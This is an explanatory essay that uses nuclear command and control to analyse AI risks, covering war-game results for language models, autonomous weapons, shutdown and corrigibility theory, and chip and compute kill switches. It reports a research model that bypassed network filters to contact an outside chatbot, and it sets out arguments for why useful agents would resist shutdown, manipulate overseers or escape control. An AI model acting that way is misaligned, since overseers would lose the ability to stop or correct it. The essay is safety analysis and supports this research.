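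### Buying time or buying confidence

The case for using AI in early warning is stronger than the case for giving it launch authority. A good system could sift far more sensor data than a person can, and so reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. That would help with both the "always" and the "never" requirements. If the system also recognised an attack sooner, leaders would have more time to think.

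But engineers have almost no data on real nuclear attacks with which to train or test such a system. A Soviet program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, was biased because its operators fed it selected data that fitted their existing belief in American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to a NATO exercise.

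Leaders may also use faster analysis to act sooner rather than to think longer. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. Shanahan worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under stress and time pressure. Petrov doubted a new system whose warning looked odd, but an officer whose system has been right for years might not. A president might not even know that AI had shaped the briefing.

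A case from the war with Iran suggests how this could happen. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN report from September 2026. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

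One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but CNN relied on four anonymous sources. It also did not say what the ship was really carrying (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). It is also unclear how much AI was to blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, said that bad analysts hid their uncertainty long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from (quoted in Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). People made every decision in this case, and a rule about launch authority would not have applied to any of those decisions.

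### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Leaders might also ask a language model for advice on how to respond to an adversary. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another and against copies of themselves as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one and told only that player.

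| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a single simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

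GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. This matters because leaders might consult such technology when they have only minutes to decide.

The percentages for all-out war are based on one or two games each. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The models played only each other, with no human players for comparison, and one side had to win. Developers have since released much stronger models. The results are a reason to test an AI adviser under time pressure, but they do not show how often one would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

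### Weapons that work without a link

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, bring the same conflict into conventional war. A drone that needs a radio link fails impotent if an enemy jams the link. A drone that carries on without the link still works, but its operators cannot call it back if they have made a mistake or the war has ended. Strategic Air Command's bombers turned for home if they heard nothing. If drones followed that rule, any enemy that could jam their links could turn them back.

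Designers can limit the harm a drone can do when out of contact by restricting it to a small area, a short time and one kind of target. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, though it limits the drone's range and can break. Neither measure lets a commander cancel an attack after losing contact.

Diplomats call the problem one of meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real, informed control over a weapon's use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions for it. The weapon's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and at least one of those people must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for the result. Meeting these conditions does not require a person to approve each shot, and such approval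 does not ensure that either condition is met.

Keating describes how human approval can become a formality. The magazine +972 reported that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces using the Maven system struck about 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. One was a school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Outdated data was the likely cause, and AI's role is still unclear.

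If people cannot follow events at that speed, they could make their decisions beforehand. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would deliberate before a mission and record what a weapon may do and under what conditions. This is predelegation to a machine, and it has the same weakness as Eisenhower's instructions, because nobody can foresee every situation. A human commander might at least notice that the instructions no longer fitted. But a directive makes clear who is responsible, and commanders can limit its scope and give it an expiry date.

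Governments disagree about the term "meaningful human control". Russia opposes using it in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition, while Pakistan supports the principle for decisions on nuclear use. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

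## What the dilemma teaches about AI that must stop when told

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, for example by searching the web and running code. Developers want agents to do authorised work reliably, and never to act without authority or continue after an order to stop. These demands resemble Feaver's "always" and "never", though AI researchers who study them rarely use his terms.

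The two demands came into conflict at OpenAI in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model that was meant to stay offline found a gap in the network filters and used it, without authorisation, to contact an outside chatbot while working on an authorised research question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

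*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) states part of this conflict precisely. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence corresponds to "always", and shutting down is part of "never". The ban on interfering with the button has a counterpart for the people around a warhead, such as the officers at Malmstrom who rigged their missiles to launch without authorization from Washington, but not for the warhead itself, which cannot influence whether the president orders its use.

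Solving the shutdown problem would meet only part of the "never" requirement, because an agent that obeyed every order to stop could still do something unauthorised before anyone noticed.

### Why a useful agent might resist

Thornley uses "prefers" as shorthand for how an agent behaves, so his argument does not depend on whether machines have desires. He imagines an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. His first theorem shows that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed. The main assumptions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, favours actions that make its preferred outcome more likely, and does not mind interfering with the button.

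An agent with no preference about the button would have no such reason to interfere. The second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build. Suppose an agent must discover facts, and can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it also ranks all outcomes consistently, each short run can tie with at most one long run. For example, if three facts in a short run tie with two in a long run, the agent must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. At most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long run can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to care when it shuts down.

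A useful agent must be patient, meaning that it will accept less now for more later, so the time and effort usually needed to interfere with a shutdown button may not deter it. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one. If it expects to be shut down before the next period, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find the 101. The third theorem shows more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button. The patience that makes an agent more useful therefore serves "always" but weakens "never", a tradeoff Feaver found with many nuclear safeguards.

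These theorems do not prove that any particular model will resist shutdown, because an agent that violates even one of their conditions may not resist. Thornley examined the conditions and found no clear way for developers to train a useful agent to violate any of them while keeping it safe to shut down. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments.

Developers could train the agent not to block the button, but it might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy or enlist another agent to help. Its aversion to blocking the button might also be too weak to hold when an unusually good opportunity arises. Sandia's engineers had a similar difficulty because they could not foresee every accident. An agent is harder to guard against than a fire in one respect, because it might patiently search for gaps in the design.

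### Designing an agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets a broader goal than obeying a shutdown button. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

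They tried to achieve this by giving an agent one score for doing its normal work and another for shutting down when its shutdown button is pressed. The scores are hard to balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing the job is worth 10, that there is an even chance of a press, and that the agent can either prevent or ensure a press with effort worth 1. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains by preventing a press, which is worth 9, compared with an average of 7 for leaving the button alone. If shutting down is worth 16, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, and might do harm on purpose to provoke them. Shutting down must be worth between 8 and 12 for the agent to gain nothing by interfering, and the less effort interference takes, the closer that value must be to 10.

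Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, had devised a method called utility indifference that keeps the two sides equal as circumstances change. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the shutdown score plus a correction, E(N | no press) − E(S | press), where N is the score for normal work, S is the score for shutting down, and E is the average the agent expects. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

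The version that Soares and colleagues analysed has two serious flaws. An agent that writes software for heavy machinery will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery also obeys the button. The agent also has a reason to press its own button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails, so waiting for the result is worth 5 points on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction then credits the agent with 10 points whichever way the coin lands, although the arm has no effect on the toss.

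Thornley later dropped the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. He proposed training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent might prefer to earn its user more money by any given shutdown time, but no amount of money would make it prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one.

This differs from indifference. Someone exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint ice cream would switch to mint if it were slightly improved. Many people would still have no settled preference after chocolate chips were added to the mint, and Thornley wants the agent's lack of preference to persist however large the improvement. He would train this by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, while keeping it from remembering its earlier choices. The method has worked on simple agents.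 Under some further conditions, the agent acts as if it could not affect when it shuts down, so it puts no resources into resisting shutdown. But this neutrality alone would not give it a reason to repair a broken shutdown button, as corrigibility requires.

### When deferring pays

Another approach relies on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a person who may let it act or switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is not certain what that is.

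Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action only when it was good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by letting a human control its off-switch.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer errs with probability e, the robot performs a good action with probability 0.6(1 − e) and a bad one with probability 0.4e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which beats acting without asking only when e is below 0.4.

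A more confident robot has less reason to defer. If the action were good with probability 0.95, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so the robot would defer only to an overseer who erred less than 5% of the time. In this game, a robot inclined to act should defer only if the overseer is less likely than the robot to be wrong. This rule is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but it makes an overconfident robot dangerous.

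Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on this kind of uncertainty. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it would be unsure only how to meet the mistaken goal its programmers gave it, not whether the goal was right.

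### Locks outside the agent

Nuclear designers put locks on bombs, and some AI researchers have proposed similar locks for the specialised chips that train and run large models. In 2024 a group including Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim suggested that several parties might have to consent before chips could be used for risky training, and compared the idea to permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Designs published in 2025 for embedded off-switches would build the lock into the chip, which would stop working without valid authorisation.

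If every party must consent, any one of them can block authorised work by refusing or by losing its key. As with mechanical locks, a two-out-of-three rule would ease this problem, provided the parties really are independent.

An attacker who stole the authority to trigger a kill switch in AI chips could shut down a country's AI services without touching its data centres, much as an enemy might disable a nuclear force by killing the only person who can order its use. Owners who feared this would have a motive to leave the locks open, as Strategic Air Command did. An off-switch therefore has its own always/never dilemma, because it must always work for its legitimate operators and never for anyone else.

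OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a halt system the company built for its own research computers. The system connects every research job that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down. Strategic Air Command's bombers followed the same principle: they turned for home unless they received a "go" message. A fault or an attack could therefore interrupt OpenAI's research, but that is a much smaller loss than leaving a dangerous model running with no way to stop it.

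The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. In September OpenAI had its alert within 15 minutes, and most of the delay came afterwards. A fast switch would not help if a monitor missed the problem or if the staff on duty were unsure whether they had the authority to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places such safeguards within "defense in depth", alongside isolated test environments and monitoring. As with nuclear safeguards, the layers protect much less if one cause can defeat several of them.

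Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches. A law that merely required a switch would leave the hardest questions open, including who may use it and what should happen if it fails.

AI safety researchers have also looked for lessons in Schlosser's *Command and Control* and found some encouraging ones. The United States spent billions of dollars on nuclear security, including codes for hundreds of missile silos, even though some of these measures made the arsenal less effective. AI developers face a similar choice when they add checks that make a model slower or less useful. Individual engineers also mattered, because they had to find the technical solutions and then persuade reluctant officials to adopt them. A written warning could help, since a superior who ignored it risked being blamed later.

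In Schlosser's history, the military often acted only after an accident and was slow to install safety devices that engineers had already designed. AI developers may not have as much time to fix their mistakes. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 also offers them little reassurance, because an AI system might form a plan of its own, which no nuclear weapon could do.

### Where the analogy weakens

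An AI agent may resemble the officer more than the warhead, since a warhead has no aims. This weakens the comparison with PALs, but not with nuclear command as a whole, which also had to manage people, or what Feaver called "wetware". Strategic Air Command required two people to watch each other near nuclear weapons, and other Minuteman crews can veto a launch. Soares and colleagues would consider such restraints a poor substitute for good motives, since they think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". But nuclear command selects reliable officers and also locks the weapons. A developer who cannot tell whether training has produced good motives likewise has reason to train for them and restrain the system too.

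The two-person rule is harder to apply to AI, because AI can be copied. Copies of a model come from the same training run, so one that checks another's work may miss exactly the same bad actions and add nothing. Two officers can also share a false belief, but they have not had identical training and experience.

Nuclear weapons sit unused, while AI systems act constantly, so even a tiny risk per action adds up. If each action had a one-in-a-million chance of being a serious unauthorised act, a million actions would bring a 63% chance of at least one. Constant use also produces evidence that nuclear engineers never had, because a widely used AI system could quickly complete the millions of actions needed to confirm such a figure. But a clean record on routine work is weak evidence of how a system will behave in rare situations. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced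 a deadline.

Stopping an AI system can itself do harm, whereas an inert bomb cannot explode. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is putting up a building when it is ordered to stop. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Engineers can reduce this problem by defining a safe stopping point for each task. A warehouse robot could put down its load and stand still. A system that runs a power grid has no such stopping point, so its operators would need people or a backup system ready to take over.

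The American government owns its nuclear weapons and can fit a lock to each one, but private companies own most advanced AI models, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on a computer without the lock. Chip locks would partly solve this, because chips are much harder to copy than software, but they would not cover the chips already in use. A president has legitimate authority over American nuclear weapons, while an AI agent may receive conflicting instructions from its developer, the business that deploys it and the person using it, and it is less clear whose orders count. Somebody has to decide who has authority over an agent before engineers can build one that never acts without it.

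### Which AI systems pose the dilemma

Feaver and Geers faced a similar question when they compared nuclear with cyber weapons. Cyber attacks, like nuclear ones, can arrive quickly and by surprise, and they involve technology that few political leaders understand. These features had led Eisenhower to consider predelegation. But a cyber attack might happen too fast for even a local commander to respond, so some defences would have to be automatic.

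The United States never fought the nuclear war it prepared for, but it is under some form of cyber attack almost all the time and tolerates the minor ones. Victims often cannot tell who launched an attack, and they can sometimes reverse the effects quickly. Feaver and Geers concluded that if cyber attacks do not threaten the existence of American society, they do not pose the always/never dilemma. In that case, leaders have less reason to accept the risks of predelegation. If they do predelegate, they are more likely to do so for defence, where an administrator can block malicious code without knowing who sent it.

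By this test, most current AI agents do not pose the dilemma. A coding agent can do expensive damage, but its owner can usually survive both the damage and the loss of the agent. Feaver and Geers's reasoning about defence suggests letting such agents act alone where people can easily undo the result, and requiring approval otherwise.

An AI system that could launch nuclear weapons, or whose warnings could lead a president to do so, would meet the test because the weapons already pose the dilemma. A model capable of helping to kill millions of people, or of escaping human control altogether, would meet it on the "never" side. The "always" side is less clear, because stopping an AI project may do much less harm than switching off a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear state that switched off its whole deterrent might invite an attack, whereas OpenAI lost time and money when it suspended training of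 its most capable models in September 2026. As long as developers can bear the losses from stopping, they can make "never" very strict without facing Feaver's dilemma in full.

That could change if a country came to depend on AI for its survival, for example to stop cyber attacks too fast for people to handle or to direct autonomous weapons. Its leaders might then see any reliable off-switch as a weakness an enemy could exploit. Sagan's history suggests that this dependence would be partly a choice, just as American leaders chose how much to demand under "always".
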